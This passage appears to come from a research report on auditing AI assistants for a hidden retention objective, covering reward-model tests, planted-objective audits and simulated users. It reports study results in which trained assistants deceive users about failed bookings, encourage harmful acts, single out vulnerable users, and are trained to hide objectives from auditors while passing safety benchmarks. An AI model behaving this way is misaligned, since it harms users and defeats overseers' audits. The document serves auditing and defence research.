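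Hooks also differ from clean closes in ways unrelated to retention. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as to particular language models' styles and answer order. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks as well as characters, so a hook on a new line could score higher because of its layout alone.

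The neutral addition controls for length. If it raises the score by 0.15 over the clean close, then only 0.25 of the 0.4 comes from the hook itself, which corresponds to a preference of 56%. One writer should write all the endings in the same layout, so that style doesn't vary between them.

An appeal to stay should be compared with an equally warm farewell, because a reward model may score a reply higher for its warmth alone. When a Meta AI user expressed thanks, Han and colleagues' P[Love] model scored an effusive blessing above a plainer "take care", although neither reply tried to keep the user in the conversation.

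With some reward models, an auditor can also track how the score changes over the course of a reply. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes one trained to give coherent scores to unfinished text. When the prompt asked for the capital of Italy, "Rome" alone scored highest. When the reply went on to say that Rome is also known as the Eternal City, the score fell at first, then partly recovered once it was clear that the addition was true. The same method would show how much a hook raises or lowers the score after the kettle answer is complete.

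A result near zero is convincing only if the test can detect a preference that is known to exist. The continuation model that Irvine and colleagues trained for Chai is a suitable check, because its labels count a reply as successful if the user writes back. If hooks did not raise that model's scores, the auditor's pairs would be faulty. P[Love] can check the opposite direction, because it gave high scores to some premature goodbyes.

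### Useful questions and idle ones

A reward model may favour questions because they help the user. For example, if a user asks how to descale "it", asking whether "it" is a kettle or a coffee machine is helpful. The auditor has to vary whether the user needs anything more, to separate useful follow-up questions from those that only prolong the conversation. The table shows invented results for two reward models. Each figure is the score for a reply that ends with the question minus the score for one that ends without it.

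| Situation | Question added | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | "Is it a kettle or a coffee machine?" | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| The request is clear and the answer complete | "What other appliances do you have?" | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| The user has written "thanks, that's all I needed" | "What other appliances do you have?" | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| The user has said goodnight | "What are you doing tomorrow?" | −0.6 | +0.4 |

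Model A rewards questions only when the user has something left to resolve, while Model B rewards them in every case. A test that used only ambiguous requests would have wrongly suggested that Model A was the one with the retention problem.

A negative difference after "that's all I needed" doesn't rule out a reward for continuation. Most reward models probably penalise replies that ignore what the user has just said, and this penalty could hide a smaller bonus for inviting an answer. The neutral addition, an unrequested fact about vinegar, ignores the user's message just as much but doesn't invite an answer, so subtracting its score from the idle question's score leaves the bonus.

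*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from a small public reward model that resembles Model A's first two rows. A user asked why waves are always on land, and a poor answer ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. When a language model replaced that question with one about which kind of wave the user meant, the score rose from −4.16 to −1.69. Removing a similar invitation to clarify from a better answer lowered its score from 4.63 to 4.31. Both the moon question and its replacement invite a reply, so a reward for continuing the conversation would not by itself explain the difference in their scores. One example can't establish how the model treats questions in general, and this one doesn't cover a user who wants to leave.

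Developers can also build the distinction into the reward. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models on requests with missing information. A question about at least one missing item scores 0.8, and one that covers them all scores 1.0. A question that misses them all scores −0.8, and answering too early scores −2.0. Because answering early carries the larger penalty, a model trained this way will still lean towards asking when in doubt.

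*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) charges for every turn. Its reward for a whole conversation is

R = F1 − λL,

where F1 measures how well the final answer covers what the user needed, L is the number of turns and λ is the price of a turn. Suppose λ is 0.05. A question that raises F1 from 0.6 to 0.9 gains 0.25, whereas one that adds nothing loses 0.05. Under this reward, a user who leaves as soon as the need is met earns the assistant more than one who stays, so it passes the satisfied-exit test.

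Without such a penalty, a long-term reward can lead a system to ask needless questions. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) describes a dialogue system trained to maximize long-term reward rather than to predict the next utterance. Judges found its replies easier to respond to than a baseline's in 52% of comparisons and harder in 23%. The system also tended to end its turns with a question and sometimes started a less relevant topic.

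### Methods for finding unsuspected preferences

The matched-response test can only confirm or reject a suspicion the auditor already has. Other methods search more widely or try to locate a preference inside the network.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every one-token reply in ten public reward models. A token is a word or word fragment, and each model's vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 to 256,000 of them. The main prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens very differently, the rankings changed with the framing of the question, and common tokens scored too high.

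An auditor could replace that prompt with a user's goodnight and rank every one-token reply, including "Goodnight" and "Wait". This would cover words nobody had thought to test. But most hooks take a whole sentence, and "Wait" could outrank "Goodnight" merely because it is more common. Because reward models differ, a result for a public one is also poor evidence about a private one.

A preference found this way may not come from the developer's feedback data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, traces some of reward models' preferences to their base language models. Before blaming annotators or user data for a preference for hooks, an auditor should test another reward model built on the same base model with different feedback data.

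Nadaf's library starts from the last step of the calculation. The reward model turns a conversation and reply into a long list of numbers, h, and computes

r = w·h + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The auditor can average h over the replies with hooks and over those with clean closes. Because the formula is linear,

average d = w·(average h with hooks − average h with clean closes).

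So looking inside the model at the last step only reproduces the result of the matched-response test. Looking earlier in the network could add information. The auditor could take the same difference in internal states there as a "continuation direction", add it while the model scores unrelated replies, and see whether their scores rise.

Nadaf did this for six concepts, and in Skywork all six raised the score, including confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. The library's separate probes, which compare biased and unbiased replies, suggested that Skywork penalises confident, long and sycophantic replies. Those probes use at most three pairs each, and Nadaf recommends that auditors supply their own. The six directions may have captured something general, such as whatever makes the model score a reply highly. An auditor who found that a continuation direction raised scores would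 have to show that unrelated directions didn't raise them as much.

Finding which part of the network is responsible is harder still. Nadaf split each model into 64 components and measured them in two ways. Attribution is the amount each component adds to the final score. Patching means swapping a component's activity between two replies and measuring how the score changes. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, a component in the last layer had the highest attribution (5.60 points), but patching it had almost no effect. Patching one in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. An auditor who used attribution to find a "retention component" might therefore remove it and see no change.

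Reward models with named dimensions look easier to inspect. ArmoRM scores a reply on 19 objectives and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. If a developer's model had an objective called "predicted return", an auditor could read its weight directly. The auditor would have to check many kinds of conversation, because the weight might be zero for a question about kettles and large for a message from a lonely user late at night. Nadaf's library averages the 19 directions by default, which would shrink a single retention objective to a nineteenth of its size, but it can also return them separately. An objective's name is weak evidence of what it measures, since a developer could train an objective called "helpfulness" on return visits.

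Sparse autoencoders try to find such dimensions in models that don't name them. They are small networks that re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large set, many of which people can interpret. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the reward is approximately

r ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant.

A feature with a positive w·dᵢ that is active on cliffhangers or pleas to stay would be worth investigating. Nadaf's library supports this analysis, but Nadaf hasn't run it. *SparseRM* (2025) builds the reward model itself from features, which would give an auditor a shorter list to check. With either method, a feature labelled "asks a question" could mix clarifying questions with idle ones.

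He and colleagues look for plain-language descriptions of a reward model's preferences. Their system takes two replies that the reward model has scored and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. A language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the first reply's score and removing it lowers the second's.

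After training on the results of such edits, the system's explanations passed in both directions 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The test is lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass. Explanations from GPT-4o without this training passed 35% to 38% of the time.

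From 100 pairs, He and colleagues distilled 15 general preferences of one public reward model. These included friendly rapport, closing summaries and practical next steps. None was for prolonging the conversation, but this is weak evidence that the model lacks that preference, since the system can only explain differences that occur in its pairs. The pairs came mostly from a general-purpose preference dataset, where few users are likely to be saying goodbye. Running the same method on a thousand conversations that end in a farewell would be a much better way to look for a retention preference.

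To repair a reward model, He and colleagues added unwanted behaviours to replies that people had already rejected, then trained the model to keep scoring those replies lower. On a benchmark of reward hacking, one model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting the behaviours. A developer could add hooks to rejected replies, train the reward model in the same way, and rerun the matched-response test to see whether the preference for hooks had gone.

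### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden objectives by planting one in a model and asking people to look for it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks's team gave a model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

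Marks's team also introduced a way to make an assistant reveal its training by having it write the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model to hide an objective mostly concerns what it writes as the assistant, so the user messages it invents may reveal the objective.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which makes the exercise repeatable. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it (example conversations or invented documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator chatted with each model, sometimes using an extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

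The behaviour closest to retention was "Emotional Bond", in which the model has a hidden goal of making the user attached to it and steers conversations towards emotional connection. The investigator found it reliably through ordinary chat because it appeared in the model's normal replies. Across all behaviours, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text.

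A retention objective that appears only when someone tries to leave would be harder to find. Its nearest equivalent in *AuditBench* is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour. When the investigator could have the model write many user messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. If a model had learned to hold on to departing users, its invented users might say goodbye unusually often.

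Tools that examine a model's internals helped less. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they raised the success rate from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16 on one version of a model that opposed AI regulation. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Investigators also misread good evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations directly described its escalating enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

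Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel had a higher success rate, finding 7 of 10 planted behaviours. All these figures may overstate the auditors' ability. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow, deliberate training can leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerges gradually, as a retention habit probably would.

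These audits also examine only the finished assistant, so they can't show whether training rewarded what they find.

### What the preference data reward

An auditor who can't obtain the reward model may be able to get the comparisons that trained it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing such data without deciding in advance what to look for. The method converts the two replies in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model then describes each feature the autoencoder finds, and a regression estimates how much that feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

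The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both replies in every pair end with a question, an auditor can't tell from the labels whether annotators like closing questions. The auditor should first check how often one reply ends with a hook, such as a question, and the other doesn't. If such pairs are very rare, the reward model's treatment of hooks depends on how it generalises from other examples, and the auditor can't determine it from the data.

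Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons released by Anthropic, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions had a 7-point higher win rate. The two replies differed in this way in 24% of pairs. This is some evidence against a general reward for continuation in that dataset, but it isn't evidence of a reward for welfare, since some of the rejected questions may have been necessary.

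Preferences often conflicted between datasets. People favored jokes and informality on Reddit but disfavored them in other datasets, so a developer who mixes several sources can't predict the result from just one. Across the datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting people's choices. The remaining third could include a small preference for hooks.

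The method is less suited to this purpose because it represents replies without the user's message. Movva and colleagues found that including the message didn't improve predictions overall. But a closing question can be useful after an ambiguous request and unwelcome after a goodnight, and a single feature for closing questions would average the two cases. An auditor could avoid this by analysing replies to farewells separately.

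A feature of a reply can also correlate with annotators' preferences without causing them. In one dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Annotators might seem to like hooks only because the language model that wrote them also gave better answers. Testing this would require matched pairs of replies that give the same answer and differ only in the hook.

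*Inverse Constitutional AI* offers a more readable summary by searching for a short list of written principles that would lead a language model to reproduce the annotators' choices. An auditor could add "prefer the reply that invites another message" to the list and see whether the model then reproduced more of the labels. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, however, their own method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

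Once an auditor has found the training examples responsible for an unwanted preference, the developer can change them. Movva and colleagues used data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, and reversed up to 1,000 labels where people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe option in 8.9% of test cases, and one trained on the corrected data did so in 46.2%, without losing accuracy elsewhere. Developers could similarly relabel pairs in which people preferred an answer ending with a hook to an equally good one that ended cleanly.

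### What a clean result would leave open

Controlling for other features can hide the preference that the auditor is looking for. Suppose a reward model trained on return visits has learned that affectionate replies bring people back. It would then score a hook no higher than an equally affectionate farewell, and the matched-response test would show no difference, even though the retention objective would still be present in the reward for affection. The auditor should report results with and without the control for tone, and check separately whether the model rewards affection too highly on practical questions, such as those about kettles.

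The replies may also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. An auditor's hooks are probably cruder than those an assistant would develop in training, and reward models can be unreliable on unfamiliar text, as Meta found with V12. Sampling many of the assistant's own answers to the same message, and pairing those that differ mainly in their endings, would work better. Repeating this at several points in training would also catch hooks that emerge later.

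Some assistants have no separate reward model to inspect. Wu describes methods that use fixed rules, which an auditor can read, and direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. DPO still implies a reward. For two replies to the same message, the difference is

β × [log(p(hook)/p₀(hook)) − log(p(clean)/p₀(clean))],

where p is the probability that the trained assistant gives a reply and p₀ is the probability before DPO. An auditor with both versions of the assistant can therefore still run the test.

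When a developer combines several rewards, the auditor needs the weighted total used in training, including any penalty for length. If the weights are secret, the auditor can't work out that total from results for each reward separately. Even if the auditor finds no reward for retention in the total, the developer could still have selected for retention later by choosing the candidate model whose users returned most often.

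No known published study has run this kind of test for retention on a production assistant's reward model. The closest result is from Han and colleagues, whose P[Love] model rewarded ending conversations too early. They noticed this while examining high-scoring replies and did not compare matched endings. Outsiders can't run the test themselves because companies keep these models private. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major lab had openly released a reward model.

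Nadaf's analysis takes about five seconds per pair on a single processor, so a company could test 200 pairs in about 17 minutes. It could publish the pairs, the average difference and its confidence interval without releasing the reward model. An outside auditor could supply the pairs so that the company didn't choose its own test.

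## Testing with simulated users

Outsiders can't score replies with a company's private reward model, but they can usually talk to its assistant. In counterfactual user simulation, an auditor replays the same conversation opening with a simulated user, usually another language model told to play a person, and changes only the assistant. The method needs no real users and can produce thousands of conversations in a day. However, its results depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves, and simulated users are especially poor at ending conversations the way real people do.

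### Changing only the assistant

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect conversation openings that each end with a message from the user.
2. Give each opening a simulated user with a fixed language model, instructions and personal details.
3. Let the tested assistant continue the conversation until the simulated user leaves or a turn limit is reached.
4. Return to the same opening and repeat this with a baseline assistant.
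5. Score both dialogues with the same rule, f, and subtract.

The result is the average difference over n openings:

D = (1/n) × Σ [f(dialogue under the tested assistant) − f(dialogue under the baseline)].

Suppose f counts the messages that the user sends after the opening.

| Opening | Tested assistant | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limescale in a kettle | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Train times | 4 | 3 | 1 |
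| A break-up | 31 | 27 | 4 |

D is about 2.7 messages. The topic affects the length far more than the assistant does, but it cancels out because the auditor compares each opening only with itself. If f has a standard deviation of σ under both assistants, and the two scores for an opening have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of D is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose two assistants are tested on the same 200 openings, conversation length has a standard deviation of 4 messages for each assistant, and the two assistants' lengths have a correlation of 0.8 across openings. The standard error of the difference in mean length is then 0.18 messages. If each assistant had its own set of 200 openings, the standard error would be 0.40 messages, and each assistant would need 1,000 openings to match the precision of the paired test.

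The meaning of D depends on the baseline. A developer can compare the same model before and after one stage of training, so that D measures what that stage changed. An outsider usually has to compare two released versions, and any difference between them, including the system prompt, could account for D.

It is safer to score something visible in the text, such as whether the assistant tries to get another message, than to count messages or have a language model judge how satisfied the user was. Counting messages treats a useful long conversation like a padded one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's judgements of satisfaction on shopping conversations whose participants had rated their own satisfaction turn by turn. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with the shoppers' own, and the ratings of people who read the transcripts did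 no better, at 0.155. The model's ratings correlated much more closely with the readers', at 0.579, so agreement between outside judges is poor evidence of how the user felt.

### Need met or unmet, leaving or staying

To tell a retention objective from a welfare objective, the auditor varies whether the simulated user's need has been met and whether the user is inclined to leave. In the opening of each conversation, the assistant suggests vinegar for the user's kettle, and the user replies with one of four messages, one for each combination of these conditions.

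| | Inclined to leave | Inclined to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Need met | "That worked, thanks. Off to bed." | "That worked, thanks. I've got an hour to kill." |
| Need unmet | "It's still white inside. Off to bed." | "It's still white inside. What else can I try?" |

Let f be 1 if the assistant tries to get another message that evening and 0 if it doesn't. The figures below are invented examples of how often f might be 1 for a baseline assistant and two versions trained from it.

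| User's situation | Baseline | Trained for retention | Trained for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need met, leaving | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| Need met, staying | 50% | 75% | 45% |
| Need unmet, leaving | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Need unmet, staying | 80% | 90% | 90% |

A retention objective rewards another message whatever the user needs, so it should raise the rate in every row, while a welfare objective should raise it only where the user still needs something. The two rows with unmet needs can't distinguish the objectives, since a good assistant would also try to help a user whose kettle is still white. The wording of the replies may be more informative. For example, "Leave the vinegar in overnight and rinse it in the morning" meets the need and lets the user end the conversation.

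As in the satisfied-exit test, the clearest evidence comes from users whose need has been met and who want to leave, because someone with free time may just enjoy the chat. The auditor should report each row separately. If 80% of users in a sample had unmet needs, and half of the users with met needs and half of those with unmet needs wanted to leave, the welfare-trained assistant would show an average rise of 15 percentage points and might look as if it had been trained for retention.

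Like the matched-response test, a test with simulated users can miss an assistant that says goodnight warmly because warmth brings people back. To detect this, the test would have to simulate several weeks and have the simulated user decide each day whether to return.

The assistant's first reply depends only on the opening, which the auditor wrote, so a simulator can't distort it. Researchers who send scripted goodbyes to companion apps rely on this. The simulator can affect the results from the next turn onwards, when the auditor wants to know whether the assistant keeps trying to persuade the user to stay and whether the user gives in.

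### Training on simulated approval

Researchers can also use simulated users to test how a reward changes an assistant before deployment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy-like support, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. In each round, training reinforced the best-rated conversations and discouraged the worst-rated ones.

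Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy assistant encouraged users to drink or steal if they wanted to, because the simulated users approved. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see errors themselves and gave bad ratings when it mentioned them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It did so even when the details didn't describe them as gullible.

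An average over all users can easily miss targeting of this kind. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and an assistant clings to all of them and to nobody else, the average rate of clinging is only 2%. A random sample of 100 user profiles has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users. Auditors should therefore simulate groups such as lonely, grieving or dependent users separately, and report D for each.

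Standard evaluations missed the problem. Training often left scores on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, they matched the original model's. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved benchmark scores, making the model look safer than it was. Having another language model veto harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

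Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what to approve of, so their experiment can't show how common real users who approve of the same things are. They also did not test retention, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the reward was a rating.

No known study has repeated the targeting experiment on current models or with real users. The closest evidence from a real product, OpenAI's sycophantic update, supports the general worry about training on users' approval but doesn't show that the assistant singled out vulnerable people.

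### Feedback after simulated consequences

Ratings may be misleading because users give them before they know how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, so an assistant can raise the rating by raising expectations. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. False promises then no longer raise the rating, provided that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant promised.

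In the main experiment, a shopping assistant knows the features of three products, and a simulated customer needs one particular feature. The customer asks questions, decides what to buy, and finds out whether the product has the feature. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

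When Liang and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead produced satisfaction of only 0.41 but utility of 0.18. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two Llama-3 assistants.

| Assistant trained on | Rating right after the chat (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
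|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A launch test that used only the immediate ratings would have distinguished a good assistant from a bad one with close to chance accuracy.

The simulator didn't need to be very good in this setting. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the simulator could look up whether a television has 8K resolution, and it would have no similar record of whether a month of nightly conversations had left someone lonelier.

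The evidence that the larger simulator resembles people is also weak. Its preferences between shops matched those of most participants in all ten scenarios tested, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

Even in hindsight, users can also judge only what they have seen. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant mentioned only a $950 model although a $770 one also had them. The customer never learned about the cheaper model, so they had no reason to complain. Similarly, someone who spends every evening with a companion app doesn't see how those evenings would have gone without it.

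Slow harms need long simulations. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. As a share of the largest possible difference between two assistants, it is at most

γ^(N+1),

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If tomorrow counts 99% as much as today, a simulation of 30 days could still miss up to 73% of that largest difference.

### Precedents from recommender systems

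A long simulation raises another problem, because an assistant can change what its users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences, and scores each one by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
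| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A survey at the end would have favoured the recommender without the penalty, because it had changed users' preferences to match what it offered. An auditor who simulates months of use should therefore record what each simulated user wanted at the start and score the outcome against those preferences as well as the final ones. The auditor also has to look at what changed, since a change in preferences isn't always harmful and can come from learning something.

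An audit of YouTube reversed the usual design by changing the user instead of the system. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), automated accounts first watched the same sequence of videos, so that they looked identical to the recommender. One account then continued with what a real user had watched, while the others followed fixed rules for choosing among the recommendations. The researchers calculated

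effect of the user's choices = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-followers' videos.

On average, the rule-following simulated users watched less partisan material than the real users, especially when the real user watched a lot of it. This suggests that users' own choices accounted for much of their partisan viewing.

An auditor could test a chatbot by replaying a real conversation up to the user's thanks and then letting a simple rule replace the user, such as "answer if the assistant asks a question, otherwise leave". The rule would send further messages only if the assistant invited them. If the real user sent many more messages than the rule did, they probably had their own reasons for staying. The rule doesn't behave like a real person, but anyone can read it, and it has no hidden tendency toward politeness.

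### How simulated users leave, tire and form habits

The language models that play users were usually trained as assistants, and they tend to keep a conversation going. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared where simulators ended conversations with where real people did. Assistants prompted to act as users had F1 scores between about 3 and 15 out of 100, and better assistants generally made worse simulators. A model trained on the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations scored about 64.

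That model learned to produce an end marker after the assistant's last reply, whatever the person's reason for stopping. It can therefore predict when people leave without distinguishing those who were satisfied from those who gave up, and the two-by-two test depends on that distinction.

Newer models still have trouble predicting when a user will leave. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, gave models 735 real conversations of eight turns each and asked after every turn whether the user would leave. GPT 5.4 picked the correct turn in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. Choosing a turn at random would be correct 12.5% of the time.

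The researchers also found a direction in a smaller model's internal activity that was associated with the user's role, and strengthened it. The share of conversations the model left early rose from 48% to 67%, but it picked the correct turn to leave at most 5.9% of the time. The change had much more effect on whether the model left than on when it left.

Some developers specify in the prompt when a simulated user should end the conversation. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) includes a simulator prompt with instructions to stop when the goal is met, frustration peaks or there is nothing left to ask. The model must also plan the conversation's length, typically four to eight turns for a task and five to twenty for an open-ended chat. If an auditor measured conversation length with such a simulator, the results would partly reflect these instructions.

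The best evidence on this problem comes from *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), which studied real decisions. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the same conversation history that a real customer had seen and asked it for the customer's next message. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulator wrote "How much?" A language model rated all the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't.

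Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the average error from 0.24 to −0.04. But the simulator now underrated buyers, and the gap between the errors for the two groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. It resisted more overall but was hardly better at distinguishing which users should resist, so checking only its average behaviour would have made the problem look fixed.

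Pairing removes some of these errors from D. If simulated users send two extra messages whichever assistant they talk to, the subtraction cancels them. It doesn't cancel errors that depend on what the assistant does, and Chen's results show that those can be large.

| Share of replies that consider buying | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| After a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
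| After a sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Difference | 41.8 points | 70.5 points |

The simulation exaggerates the difference by about 70%. Pitches and neutral questions came at different moments, so neither the simulated difference nor the real one is purely the effect of the pitch. Still, a retention audit could go wrong in the same way. If simulated users respond too readily to "Don't go yet", the audit will overestimate how many real people such appeals would keep talking, though it may still correctly measure how often the assistant makes them.

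Tiredness is also difficult to simulate. Meshi and colleagues list "unreasonable patience" among the faults of simulators, and a language model doesn't tire as a conversation gets longer. Jeong and colleagues found that the internal signal for the user's role weakens as a simulated conversation goes on, so the simulated user may be behaving more like an assistant by the time a real person would be getting tired.

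Habits take weeks to form, and most simulations cover a single conversation. Developers can add memory by giving the simulator summaries of earlier sessions, but reading that someone has chatted every night for a month is not the same as having the habit. Models trained on long records of behaviour may do better. The engagement simulator in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) improved steadily as its record of each user's past engagement grew from 10 entries to 150. It may have learned something about habits, but because it predicts only engagement, its predictions can't distinguish a routine the user values from a compulsion. Its developers also use it to guide training rather than to audit that training.

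### Making simulators realistic and checking them

One way to improve a simulator is to train it against a discriminator, a model trained to tell simulated users from real ones. In *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025), the discriminator estimates after each user message the probability p that the user is real. The message's reward is the change in log(p/(1 − p)), so a message that lowers p from 0.6 to 0.3 has a reward of about −1.25. *DIAL* takes the two worst messages in a conversation, generates eight alternatives for each, and uses DPO to train the simulator towards the more convincing ones. It then trains a new discriminator and repeats the process.

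Zhu and colleagues developed the method mainly for Ash, the mental-health chatbot, where the trained simulators predicted differences in failure rates between versions fairly well. On a public benchmark of staged booking conversations, the share of simulated users who completed the task fell from 98.3% to 93.0% over three rounds. They suggest that the more realistic users may have been less compliant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, similarly reward a simulator for replies that a judge can't distinguish from the real user's.

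A simulator can pass such a test with today's assistant and still react wrongly to a different assistant. Zhu and colleagues give the Ash simulator a summary of the real session it is replaying. This keeps it on topic, but in a counterfactual test the summary would describe what happened with the original assistant, perhaps including how the session ended. An auditor would have to limit the summary to the opening of the session.

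Meshi and colleagues tested whether simulated users react to a changed assistant as people do. They had 897 paid participants shop with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one, and collected 4,146 conversations. Participants' average frustration score was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the confusing one. They then built simulators using only conversations with the helpful assistant and had them talk to the confusing one. Those built from real conversations became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had, and followed the human pattern more closely than a simulator that relied on a prompt alone.

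A trained discriminator still recognised nearly all of the simulated conversations as fake, including those from the better simulators. Sounding human is therefore separate from reacting like a human, which matters more for this audit. The confusing assistant was unhelpful rather than clingy, so this experiment does not show how the simulators would respond to an assistant that answered well and then asked them to stay.

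The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Simulated users were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback while people expressed dissatisfaction. An auditor should repeat the test with several simulators and shouldn't use the simulators' ratings as the score.

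A company could check a simulator by removing the closing question from a random half of replies to real users who had said they were finished. Suppose 12% of users wrote back with the question and 4% without it, while the simulator predicted 60% and 5%. The simulator would correctly predict that the question makes users more likely to write back, but its estimate of the effect would be almost seven times too large. An auditor could use it to compare assistants' behaviour, but not to estimate how many real users they would keep talking.

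## A mental-health chatbot with a published reward

An auditor can read the reward used to train Ash, a mental-health app from the start-up Slingshot AI, instead of inferring it from the chatbot's behaviour. A September 2026 paper by the company's researchers gives the sign of every term in the reward, the alternatives they tried and the results of a live test. It also explains why depression surveys were too sparse to train on.

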